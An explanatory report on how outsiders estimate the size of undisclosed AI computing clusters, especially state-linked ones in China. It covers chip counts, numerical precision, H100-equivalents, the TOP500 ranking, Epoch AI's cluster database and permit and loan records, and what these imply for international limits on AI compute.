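# Undisclosed AI clusters in state-linked infrastructure: how outsiders estimate them and what this means for agreements on compute

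## What outsiders need to know about an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a set of specialised chips networked closely enough to work on one task, such as training a large language model. Models generally perform better when trained with more computation, so the size of a country's clusters affects what its developers can build. Many operators do not publish the size of their clusters. This happens everywhere, but it draws most attention in China, where many of the operators also have some tie to the state. Foreign governments, researchers and journalists therefore have to estimate the figures. They want them for enforcing export controls (the American rules that restrict sales of the best chips to China) and for comparing countries. They would also need them for any agreement between states to limit the computing power, or compute, used for AI.

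The biggest AI clusters are industrial in scale. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware, and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. It also found that the computing speed of the leading clusters had doubled every nine months since 2019.

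Careful researchers can publish different sizes for what looks like the same site because it is hard to decide where one cluster stops and the next begins. Pilz and colleagues considered defining a cluster as a single building, a campus, everything within a fixed radius of a few miles, or any group of chips able to train a large model together. The last definition comes closest to what matters, since some companies have trained a model across several campuses. But applying it requires details of the network that public reports almost never give, so they settled on the campus. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI hardware, instead counts data centres, which it defines as buildings that share an owner or operator and stand less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them.

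The most important specifications are the type and number of chips, which together determine the cluster's peak speed. The type can matter as much as the number. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion operations per second and Huawei's Ascend 910B at 376 trillion, at the same precision (explained later). The network is the next most important, because chips training one model constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them waiting. But an operator can fix a poor network later for roughly 10–20% of the cluster's cost, by Pilz and colleagues' figures, so it would be unwise to write off a badly connected cluster.

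Outsiders can check a chip count against the cluster's power draw. Pilz and colleagues multiply the chips' rated power by 2.03 to account for the rest of the server hardware, then by a factor for cooling and other overheads (1.10 for 2025). For Colossus, with chips rated at 700 watts each, that gives about 310 megawatts. But power is an unreliable guide to computing capacity unless outsiders know which chip the cluster uses. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, draws less power than Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana (946 megawatts compared with 1,037), but has over a third more computing capacity.

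Outsiders need to know where a cluster is so that they can point a satellite at it and check whether the chips are really in one place. They need to know who uses the chips because owners often rent them out. A state-owned data centre may serve a private laboratory, and chips in one country may serve a developer in another. Outsiders also need to know how much of the time the chips are in use. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption at large AI data centres is 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. An idle cluster adds nothing to this year's models, but its owner could use it next year.

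### From chips to training compute

The standard estimate of the work that goes into a model multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Multiplying peak speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s), by time in seconds gives a number of operations (FLOP). Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach while training, not the share of chips in use. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs; chips lose the rest waiting for memory and the network.

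Epoch AI applies the formula to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training its iGPT-L version took roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and a precision at which the V100 reaches 125 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

An outsider looking at an undisclosed cluster may not know the chip type or the chip-days, both of which OpenAI had supplied. In an invented example, a provincial data centre announces "more than 10,000 AI chips" and says nothing else. Outsiders think the number is between 10,000 and 20,000, cannot tell whether the chips are Ascend 910Bs or H100s, and assume the usual range of utilisation. Suppose, generously, that they also know the training run lasted 100 days.

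| | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2.0 |
| Peak speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s, 16-bit) | 376 | 989 | 2.6 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Training compute over 100 days (FLOP) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^25 | 8.8 |

The individual uncertainties are each at most a factor of 2.6, but together they make the estimate uncertain by a factor of almost nine. If an agreement banned training runs above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, this run could be well under the limit or nearly three times over it.

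The bottom line assumes the worst case, in which every error points the same way. The errors probably are not independent. Blablová and Rahman mention historically poor utilisation in large clusters of Huawei chips, so the slower chip and the lower utilisation tend to occur together, and the true figure could realistically be at the bottom of the range. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the usual method of combining them would shrink the range from a factor of 8.8 to about 3.7.

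Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by their uncertainty. A "confident" estimate should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 31, each with 90% probability. Its estimate for GPT-4 is "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, researchers can count the operations directly without knowing the hardware. Epoch AI prefers this method when possible, but it measures only the compute used to train one model and gives little information about what else the cluster could do.

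### Precision and H100-equivalents

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number in a calculation. Pilz and colleagues compare it to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as "$15 billion". The shorter form takes less memory and computation, so the same chip runs far faster at low precision. Scientific simulation traditionally needs 64 bits. AI developers mostly trained models with 32 bits until the late 2010s, then moved to 16, and have since been moving to 8.

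Advertised speeds can also mislead. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit ones. According to a footnote in its datasheet, these figures assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips values set to zero. Without sparsity, the speeds halve to about 0.99 petaflop/s (10^15 operations per second) at 16-bit and 1.98 at 8-bit. These "dense" figures are the ones to use for training, since most frontier training runs, as far as Epoch AI knows, don't use sparsity.

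An announcement that leaves out the precision can therefore mean very different things. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, an article of July 2025 that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, has an example. Chinese government statements credited a data centre in Xinjiang with 24,000 petaflops, and the article equates this to around 12,000 H100s. The conversion is right only on some readings of the number:

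| If the 24,000 petaflop/s are | One H100 supplies (petaflop/s) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96 | 6,100 |
| 8-bit dense, or 16-bit with sparsity | 1.98 | 12,100 |
| 16-bit dense | 0.99 | 24,300 |
| 64-bit | 0.067 | 358,000 |

The last row is absurd for a site of this kind, so a reader can rule it out. The first three are all believable, but they differ by a factor of four. Specialists also make mistakes here. The same article's table of chip speeds lists the H100's dense 16-bit speed as 495 trillion FLOP/s, which is half the true value.

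To compare clusters built from different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres divides a site's total dense 8-bit speed by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100e, because each performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. Colossus 2 comes to about 1.1 million H100e.

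The H100 equivalent is a convenient but rather crude unit. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 76% of the H100's 16-bit speed on paper, but in tests by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, it reached about 60% of the H100's performance. Software explains some of the gap between the rated and actual performance of Chinese chips. Nvidia has refined CUDA, the programming tools for its chips, for over fifteen years, while developers complain that Huawei's newer tools crash often and lack good documentation.

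H100-equivalents measure capacity for inference, the running of finished models, even less well. Pilz and colleagues give the example of the H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. It has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but matches it on some inference work because it moves data in and out of memory so fast. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that also covers memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page shows that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, compared with 2.6-fold for plain 8-bit speed. A limit written in H100-equivalents would work fairly well for training but could miss a large build-up of capacity for deployment.

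### Degrees of state link

"State-linked" covers several relationships, which differ in who could order a disclosure. Governments own some data centres outright, such as the one planned for Yiwu County in Xinjiang. The central government is the controlling owner of the state telecom companies (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom), which run clusters, sell computing to others and in some cases train models themselves. China Telecom's TeleChat2-115B is among the largest Chinese training runs in Pilz and colleagues' comparison.

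Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek are private firms. The state does not own their clusters, though the firms work under state planning and need official approvals, and Beijing urges Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Government machines are another group, which includes the national supercomputing centres, long used for open science, and classified military and intelligence systems. As owner, Beijing could instruct the first two groups to declare their chips. It would have to use its powers as a regulator to get private firms to do the same. It might well want to keep the classified machines out of any declaration.

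The Tom's Hardware article does not separate these issues, saying only, "Since Chinese companies are state-controlled entities, they tend not to disclose specifications". The observation has some merit. Pilz and colleagues found that official Chinese announcements often omit the chip type, the number of chips or the numerical precision, that "computing zones" report one total for several separate campuses, and that some sources count server racks, which are hard to convert into chip counts. They found the same problems in other countries, but less often.

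State links do not explain why AI clusters go undisclosed, as plans for Xinjiang show. One article's figures for the region come from investment documents, tenders and filings that arose from operators' dealings with the state, and in which the operators named the restricted Nvidia chips they meant to install. A state-owned project in Yiwu accounts for about 70% of the planned capacity.

Private Chinese firms are sometimes quite open about their AI training. ByteDance described its MegaScale training system in enough detail that Pilz and colleagues could add the cluster to their database from that account alone. They found a plausible cluster for about two-thirds of the largest Chinese training runs, compared with about half of the largest runs worldwide. Huawei has disclosed training runs on several thousand of its own chips. Even so, the database held only about 3% of the advanced Nvidia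 chips that press reports attributed to ByteDance, and none of those attributed to Tencent. Both companies are private, so state ownership cannot explain these gaps.

### Why operators stay silent

Fear of sanctions is the best-supported explanation for the secrecy. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, Chinese supercomputer announcements frequently led to American sanctions. The US government put the manufacturer Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Pilz and colleagues think this likely led China to release less information and, in 2022, to stop submitting machines to the TOP500, the public ranking of supercomputers. The timing fits, but this is an inference, because the operators have not given their reasons. Firms that use Huawei's chips have a similar worry, because American rules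 treat the use of those chips anywhere in the world as a possible violation.

Hiding where chips came from is a plausible motive for secrecy, but it is less well supported. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 AI chips into China in 2024, and a buyer of smuggled chips has a reason to keep quiet. However, the Xinjiang operators named restricted chips in official filings, so either they did not expect foreigners to read the filings or they did not much care. Pilz and colleagues left their method for finding Chinese clusters out of the paper because, after earlier reports cited Chinese websites, some of the pages were redacted or replaced with malware. These changes are decent evidence of concealment, but they don't establish the motive.

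Ordinary business motives can explain commercial secrecy in China, as they can elsewhere. A company may want to keep rivals unsure of its position, and one that buys chips for its own use gains little from publicising clusters other than its largest.

The remaining two suggestions are weaker. Military secrecy surely explains the silence around classified machines. For other machines, the evidence is that Washington cited military use when it imposed sanctions, which shows that American officials suspected military use but not that China withheld details because of it. The suggestion that operators are embarrassed about idle capacity is guesswork. Tom's Hardware reported that construction in China continued despite slowing demand for compute, so some operators may have empty halls, but this doesn't establish that embarrassment led them to withhold specifications.

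### What American operators withhold

American companies also leave much of their computing capacity undisclosed. Pilz and colleagues compared their database with public estimates of the chips each company held or had bought by the end of 2024. The database contained about 43% of Meta's H100s, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's, as well as under 4% of the TPUs that Google makes for itself. Coverage varied more among American firms than between the two countries. Overall, the database captured an estimated 10–20% of computing capacity in China and about the same in the United States. This does not necessarily mean that operators in the two countries are equally open, because what researchers find depends only partly on what operators choose to reveal. Reaching similar coverage took two Chinese-language analysts and an unpublished search method.

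Epoch AI has since searched for American sites that companies do not announce. The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, but did not give their exact location. Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county, found new buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched them to a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while studying a nearby Meta site in New Albany, Ohio.

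Local permits provide much of the remaining information. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and because the generators pollute, American operators normally need an air-quality permit. The application can list the number and size of the generators, and often the owner, the address and the building plans. Many local governments put these documents online, so outsiders can learn about an American data centre even if the company discloses nothing. Permit rules vary a good deal around the world, and this probably explains more of the difference in what outsiders can learn about the two countries than any difference in how open their companies are.

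Even so, the search has limits. In November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's project covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. A year later, with 96 sites, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45%, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. The project misses smaller data centres, below about 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute. Even when Epoch AI has measured a site well, the tenant may be unknown, because the contracts under which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity are often secret.

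Much as in China, the US government discloses the size of some of its computers but not others. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, was built for science, and its count of 27,648 Nvidia V100s is public. The National Security Agency does not publish chip counts for its computers.

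## What the TOP500 list and Epoch's cluster database miss in China

Oak Ridge enters its big machines in the TOP500, a supercomputer ranking published twice a year since 1993. The ranking depends entirely on owners volunteering their results. As its co-founder Jack Dongarra explained in the South China Morning Post's 2022 article *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, an operator runs a test calculation called Linpack and submits the result to the list's website.

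Linpack measures a machine's speed by having it solve a very large set of simultaneous equations using 64-bit numbers. The number of operations is known (roughly two-thirds of the cube of the number of equations), and dividing it by the running time gives the speed. According to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), the run that put LineShine, a Chinese machine, at the top of the list in June 2026 solved 37.6 million equations. That takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations. LineShine scored 2.198 exaflop/s (one exaflop/s is 10^18 operations per second), so the run must have lasted about four and a half hours. The TOP500 lists this measured speed beside the theoretical peak.

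### When and why China stopped submitting

Accounts of when China left the TOP500 list differ by up to six years. insideHPC, a trade publication, dates the withdrawal to 2017; *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (Jon Peddie Research, 2026) to 2019; Pilz and colleagues to 2022; and *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* (The Next Web) to 2023.

China can't have completely stopped submitting machines in 2017, because the number of Chinese machines on the list was still rising in November 2019. CDRinfo counted 227 that month, up from 219 six months before. The 2017 date may come from confusion with the last year a Chinese machine ranked first. The count fell to 173 in mid-2022, and Data Center Dynamics gives 134 for June 2023 and 63 for November 2024. But the decline can't show exactly when submissions ended, because old machines stay on the list until faster ones push them off.

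Statements from 2022 are better evidence. A Chinese scientist involved in the rankings told the South China Morning Post that the country's supercomputing research institutions had "indefinitely halted" sending data. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College who studies Chinese industry, told the same newspaper that some universities still sent theirs. Most likely, the national centres began holding back their new flagship machines in 2021 and had stopped submitting altogether by mid-2022, while a few other organisations kept submitting for a little longer, perhaps into 2023.

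The scientist, an insider who spoke anonymously, blamed "trade frictions" with the United States, which supports the sanctions explanation. By then Washington had put at least 12 Chinese entities connected with supercomputing on its export blacklist, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. One was the national centre in Wuxi, which developed TaihuLight, the world's top-ranked machine in 2016 and 2017. The universities made Zhou unsure whether there had been an order from the top, but an order could have covered only the national centres.

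Some American operators also don't submit their systems to the TOP500. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois is one of them, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). Cloud companies rarely submit, because a Linpack run takes up engineers' time and a machine that could be earning money.

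### How outsiders sized OceanLight and Tianhe-3

The most important machines missing from the TOP500 list were Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3. OceanLight, which started up in 2021, was probably the first computer to pass one exaflop/s. Dongarra said in 2022 that everyone in the field knew these machines existed, because researchers had published papers about using them, but that without a Linpack result "their performance remains a mystery".

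Outsiders pieced the figures together from published chip designs, informants, and papers that Chinese teams had entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in scientific computing. The papers are useful because a team competing on speed has to explain how many processors it used. Multiplying that number by the rated speed of one processor gives the machine's peak speed. Pilz and colleagues list OceanLight with about 108,000 processors and 5.95 exaflop/s at 16-bit precision, or about 55 trillion operations per second per processor. They give no figures for its power or cost.

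The most widely repeated estimates come from David Kahaner, who directs the Asian Technology Information Program, a group that follows Asian computing. Data Center Dynamics reports his figures:

| | Peak (exaflop/s, 64-bit) | Sustained (exaflop/s, 64-bit) | Sustained ÷ peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | 1.3 | 1.05 | 81% |
| Tianhe-3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 76% |

These ratios are believable, since TaihuLight and LineShine reached 74% and 80% of their peaks on Linpack. But this is weak support, because anyone who had estimated the peak could have calculated the sustained figure by assuming a typical ratio.

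LineShine offers a better test of the method, because a research paper described it before its owners submitted anything. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* drew on that paper and reported 20,480 nodes (a node is one computer in the cluster) with two processors each. Dongarra's later report put each processor's speed at 60.3 trillion operations per second, which implies a peak of 2.47 exaflop/s for those nodes. That estimate would have been 10% below the official figure of 2.736 exaflop/s, because the full machine had 22,680 nodes. A research team may not use all of a machine, so estimates from papers will tend to be low.

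Journalists can add bigger errors. The same article gave the machine 2,451,840 processor cores, but its own figures multiply to 12,451,840, so someone had dropped the first digit. The headline speed of 1.54 exaflop/s matches neither LineShine's peak nor its Linpack result.

The Chinese Society of Computer Science also publishes a national ranking of supercomputers. Its 2024 edition left out every exascale machine (faster than one exaflop/s). The top entry was an unnamed system at an unnamed supercomputing centre, with a Linpack speed of 0.488 exaflop/s. If Kahaner is right about Tianhe-3, a reader who trusted the list would have underestimated the speed of China's fastest computer by a factor of 2.7. The usual explanation is that the compilers wanted to avoid provoking more sanctions, which is plausible, but nobody involved has confirmed it. Foreign outlets also disagree about whether the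 list included new machines. Data Center Dynamics found none, whereas insideHPC, reading it through Google Translate, found two small ones.

### LineShine and the return to the list

In November 2025, the fastest Chinese machine on the TOP500 was still TaihuLight, at 0.093 exaflop/s. That month insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China had several exascale machines but no longer took part in the list. Seven months later China's LineShine entered in first place with 2.198 exaflop/s, over 20% ahead of the American machine El Capitan. Anyone using the list to track China would have seen its best computer become 24 times faster in that time.

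Most of that jump had happened years earlier. On Kahaner's figures, Tianhe-3 was already 14 times faster than TaihuLight, and LineShine is only 1.7 times faster than Tianhe-3. LineShine is a new machine, whose development began in 2023, but if its owners had kept quiet about it, as the owners of Tianhe-3 did, the record would have shown no growth at all.

The submission also distorted the worldwide total. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose 25% between the two lists, from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). LineShine alone accounted for 59% of the increase.

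LineShine's owners disclosed a good deal about it. The machine is in the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, a state facility, and has no graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI clusters use. Each of its LX2 processors has 304 cores and draws 690 watts. Dongarra's report also describes the memory, the network, the software and the scientific projects running on the machine, including simulations of the climate and the human brain.

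The listed figures are consistent with each other. The 13,789,440 cores correspond to 45,360 processors, which at 60.3 trillion operations per second each would give a peak of 2.735 exaflop/s, almost exactly the listed value. The processors would draw about 31 of the reported 42 megawatts, leaving a reasonable 11 megawatts for everything else. Jon Peddie Research called the listing a confirmation of earlier claims about the machine. That slightly overstates the evidence, since the owners ran the test themselves, but it would take some care to invent a full set of figures that pass these checks.

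They did not disclose who makes the processor or what manufacturing process is used. American officials would probably most like to know this, because export controls aim to keep China from acquiring advanced chipmaking.

The owners' reason for submitting a result is less clear. The Next Web reports that Dongarra heard the designers felt free to enter the machine because it had no government funding. Outsiders can't easily check this, and it would be a little surprising for a machine in a national centre. According to Shenzhen Government Online, the city government's website, the chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs that centre and another in Guangzhou. The site also publicised the ranking and stressed that all the hardware and software were Chinese. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the entry reflected Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency.

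That seems the better explanation. Announcing a machine built from American chips could prompt Washington to cut off the supply, and a Chinese-made machine carries less of that risk. The remaining danger is to the processor's manufacturer, whose identity the owners kept secret.

China submitted LineShine to the TOP500 but has not resumed reporting its large systems in general. In November 2026 LineShine was still first, the top ten had not changed since June, and, according to TOP500 (2026), "No other big system from China was reported". If Kahaner's sustained performance figures are right, Tianhe-3 and OceanLight would have ranked fourth and fifth had they been submitted.

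### Why Linpack is a poor guide to AI

Even with full participation, the TOP500 would be a poor guide to AI clusters. Linpack requires 64-bit numbers, while AI developers train mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit ones. Chip speeds at different precisions used to rise together, but makers of AI chips have since added circuits that speed up only low-precision work. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100s, with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. They score 0.56 and 0.44 exaflop/s on Linpack, but Eagle's peak at 8-bit precision is almost seven times higher.

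The ranking can even reverse. The table compares Linpack speeds with 16-bit peak speeds. Eagle's 16-bit peak is half the 8-bit figure that Pilz and colleagues give.

| | TOP500 rank, June 2026 | Linpack (exaflop/s, 64-bit) | Peak (exaflop/s, 16-bit) | H100s with the same 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 1 | 2.20 | 11 | 11,000 |
| Frontier (US) | 3 | 1.35 | 14 | 14,600 |
| Eagle (US) | 7 | 0.56 | 15 | 14,700 |
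| OceanLight (China) | not listed | 1.05 (estimate) | 6 | 6,000 |
| Colossus (US) | not listed | none | 198 | 200,000 |

Judging by specifications, the seventh-ranked machine on the TOP500 list is better suited to AI training than the first. Colossus, which is not on the list, had 18 times LineShine's 16-bit speed by March 2025.

The TOP500 organisers also publish results for a mixed-precision version of the test, which lets machines do much of the work with numbers stored in fewer bits. LineShine came fourth on this version with 7.92 exaflop/s, 3.6 times its ordinary Linpack score. A SoftBank machine in Japan, built from recent Nvidia chips, scored 24 times its ordinary result. The mixed-precision test is a better guide to AI performance, but few owners have run it.

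LineShine can still be used for AI. Dongarra describes it as a machine for both simulation and AI, and researchers have trained scientific models on it. But company clusters matter much more for China's ability to train large language models, and such clusters rarely appear on the TOP500 list in any country.

### How Epoch AI's database finds clusters

Pilz and colleagues tried to find such clusters without waiting for their owners to submit them, and Epoch AI later published the resulting database. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. They collected over 20,000 web pages and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract the names and chip counts of any clusters mentioned. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 2,500 or so candidates by hand.

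Epoch's researchers added clusters from papers about AI models, published compilations of Chinese machines and the TOP500 itself. TOP500 entries often give only the total number of accelerator cores, so the researchers divided that total by the number of cores on each chip to get the number of chips. To count as an AI supercomputer, a cluster had to be at least 1% as fast as the fastest one operating when it started up. The final analysis used 470 clusters.

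These methods can find only clusters that someone has written about. The database covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025, and its coverage was uneven. A press estimate put the number of H20s, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, at one million, but the analysis included none. The researchers had found about 30,000 that DeepSeek probably owned, but left them out because they could not tell whether the chips were all in one place.

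The United States had about 75% of the computing speed in the clusters Epoch's database included, and China had 15%. Pilz and colleagues think this split is broadly representative because coverage was similar in both countries. But coverage could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. If they had found 20% of American capacity and only 10% of Chinese capacity, China's true share would be about 25%. If those coverage rates were reversed, its share would be about 8%. (Both figures assume 15% coverage for the rest of the world.) The United States leads in both cases, but the size of its lead is quite uncertain.

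Missing details can also change the comparison. In the database, the United States has 4.8 times China's computing speed at 16-bit precision, but 7.7 times as many H100-equivalents (850,000 against 110,000). The paper's text gives the ratio as "almost 9", which matches neither figure. The two ratios probably differ partly because of secrecy about chip types. To calculate H100-equivalents, the researchers took each cluster's highest known speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits and divided it by the H100's 8-bit speed. If a Chinese source didn't name the chip and the researchers knew only the 16-bit speed, they would count only half the H100-equivalents of a cluster whose chips ran twice as fast at 8 bits.

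### Did China's share rise between 2019 and 2022?

In Epoch's database, China's share of computing speed grew from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15% by March 2025. If these figures are accurate, China nearly caught up with the United States and then fell far behind, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise was real or appeared because they had found only a small fraction of clusters.

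One reason to doubt the figures for China is that they depend heavily on a single machine. OceanLight, whose speed outsiders worked out without an official result, made up nearly a third of the Chinese capacity recorded for 2021. Without it, China's share at the start of 2022 would have been roughly 31%.

There is some evidence that the underlying Chinese growth was real. Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese total with estimates by International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm:

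| End of year | Database, China (exaflop/s, 16-bit) | IDC, China (exaflop/s, 16-bit) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

If IDC's totals are right, coverage of China hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, so the researchers were not simply getting better at finding Chinese clusters. But they may have missed big clusters owned by American companies in those years, which would have inflated China's share. They could not test this because they found no reliable American total to compare with. China probably added a lot of computing capacity, but the evidence that it reached 40% of the world's total is much weaker.

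The last row shows the LineShine problem again. Recorded Chinese capacity grew 3.5-fold in 2024, but IDC's estimate grew only 1.7-fold. The roughly twofold difference came from finding a larger share of the clusters.

### Anonymous entries and rounded numbers

Epoch AI publishes its Chinese entries without names or links to sources, and rounds their values to one significant figure. It says it did this after reports that Chinese owners had become less open as American think tanks wrote more about them. It wants to keep owners from removing the information it relies on, and may give trusted researchers the full data on request.

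Rounding matters more for some numbers than for others. A published "20,000 chips" can mean anything from 15,000 to 24,999:

| Published number of chips | Possible true number | True number compared with published |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500–14,999 | 5% lower to 50% higher |
| 20,000 | 15,000–24,999 | 25% lower to 25% higher |
| 50,000 | 45,000–54,999 | 10% lower to 10% higher |
| 90,000 | 85,000–94,999 | 6% lower to 6% higher |

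This has little effect on national totals, because the errors mostly cancel. If 20 clusters each had a published size of 20,000 chips, and their true sizes were spread evenly over the possible range, their true total would probably be within about 5% of 400,000.

Individual clusters are harder to track because their published chip counts are rounded. An operator could expand from 15,000 chips to 24,000 without changing the published number, while going from 24,900 to 25,000 would raise it from 20,000 to 30,000. Dividing a cluster's speed by its chip count can help identify the chip it uses, but rounding makes this check unreliable. If a cluster's rounded figures are 20,000 chips and 10 exaflop/s at 16-bit precision, its speed per chip could be anywhere from 380 trillion to 1,000 trillion operations per second, almost the whole range from Huawei's Ascend 910B to Nvidia's H100.

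Still, the missing sources are a bigger problem than the rounding. For other countries, readers can usually follow a link, often to an archived copy of the page, and check whether Epoch AI read it correctly. They can't do that for China, where the sources are hardest to interpret. Pilz and colleagues left 92 entries out of their analysis as possible duplicates and 36 because they were, or might have been, spread over several sites. Such judgements matter especially in China, where one announcement may combine several campuses, but outsiders can't repeat those judgements from the public file.

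Epoch AI's worry about publicity is reasonable, since earlier publicity apparently led to redacted pages. Archiving preserves existing pages, but owners may still stop publishing new ones. Anonymity should reduce the risk, though a determined official could find the pages with much the same searches.

It is unclear how much information researchers have lost because of publicity. Pilz and colleagues added fewer Chinese clusters in 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024, and they conclude that greater secrecy had only a limited effect on their coverage. LineShine's owners wanted the attention. The risk that a page will be taken down probably depends on what it reveals. A tender naming restricted Nvidia chips is much more likely to disappear after an American report than a press release about a domestic processor.

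Hiding the clusters' names seems worthwhile for estimates of national capacity, because readers lose little precision and Epoch AI may keep its sources. But the public data isn't good enough to support claims about a particular cluster. Giving trusted researchers access helps only if some of them check the entries and publish what they find. An outside team could examine a random sample of the Chinese entries in confidence and report how many it would have counted differently, without naming any clusters. Epoch AI has now retired the database and directs users to its newer one on data centres, but the results would still be useful for work on the period up to early 2025.

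## Data centres found through permits and loan documents

Foreign readers have obtained some Chinese records that name restricted chips. Bloomberg's July 2025 investigation, *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, drew on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings from Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China. Developers there planned to install more than 115,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Selling the developers these chips legally required an American licence, and the US government had not granted any.

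Local governments approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, as Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports. Some outlets, such as Wccftech in *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers*, give 36, probably because they took Bloomberg's loose phrase "some three dozen data centers" as an exact number.

Tom's Hardware puts Yiwu County's 70% share of the planned capacity at around 80,500 chips, but that figure is less precise than it looks because both the 70% and the 115,000 total are rounded. The article also calls the site a single state-owned data centre, whereas Bloomberg describes a compound, and its reporters asked eight data centre operators in Yiwu for interviews. If several operators each planned their own hall, the roughly 80,000 chips might never have formed one cluster, even if all of them had been delivered.

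### What an approval can establish

An investment approval is good evidence of what a developer wanted to build, which chip it planned to use and whether local officials agreed. But a developer can get one before buying anything, so it can't show that the chips arrived, were installed or are in use. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects had moved past approval and were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025).

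Nyocor, an energy company based in Tianjin, planned to install 625 servers with eight H100s each, or 5,000 chips in total, starting with 250 servers. The Decoder reports that Nyocor meant to lease those first 250 to Infinigence AI, a company that wants to sell computing like a utility. An outsider's estimate therefore depends on whether it covers the whole plan or only the first phase, which would have 2,000 chips.

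When officials approved these projects, Chinese firms could still legally buy the slower H20, which Washington did not restrict until April 2025. The developers asked for the H100 and H200 anyway, which Tom's Hardware takes as a sign that they needed the extra performance. It calculates that replacing 115,000 H100s would take 380,000 to 770,000 H20s, but the lower figure is based on a mistaken 16-bit speed for the H100. With the correct speed, the figure is about 770,000 at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision.

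At least some of the plans also had substantial funding. An employee of one of the largest investors in Yiwu told Bloomberg that the company would put about 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) into the project in 2025 and 2026. Colossus's hardware cost about $35,000 per chip. At that price, the money would buy about 20,000 chips, a quarter of the Yiwu total, though smuggled chips would probably cost more.

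The plans look weakest on chip supply. The documents do not explain how the developers would get the chips, and the companies and officials involved would not say. Bloomberg interviewed more than ten people, including American investigators and people involved in China's black market, and none knew of a network that could obtain over 100,000 restricted chips and send them to one place. Two former senior Biden administration officials estimated that there were about 25,000 such chips in China. The 39 projects called for 4.6 times as many, and Yiwu alone for more than three times as many.

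The former officials' estimate may have been too low, since some others put smuggling at more than 100,000 chips in 2024. Even at that rate, the projects would have needed all the chips smuggled into China in about a year, and other Chinese firms wanted them too.

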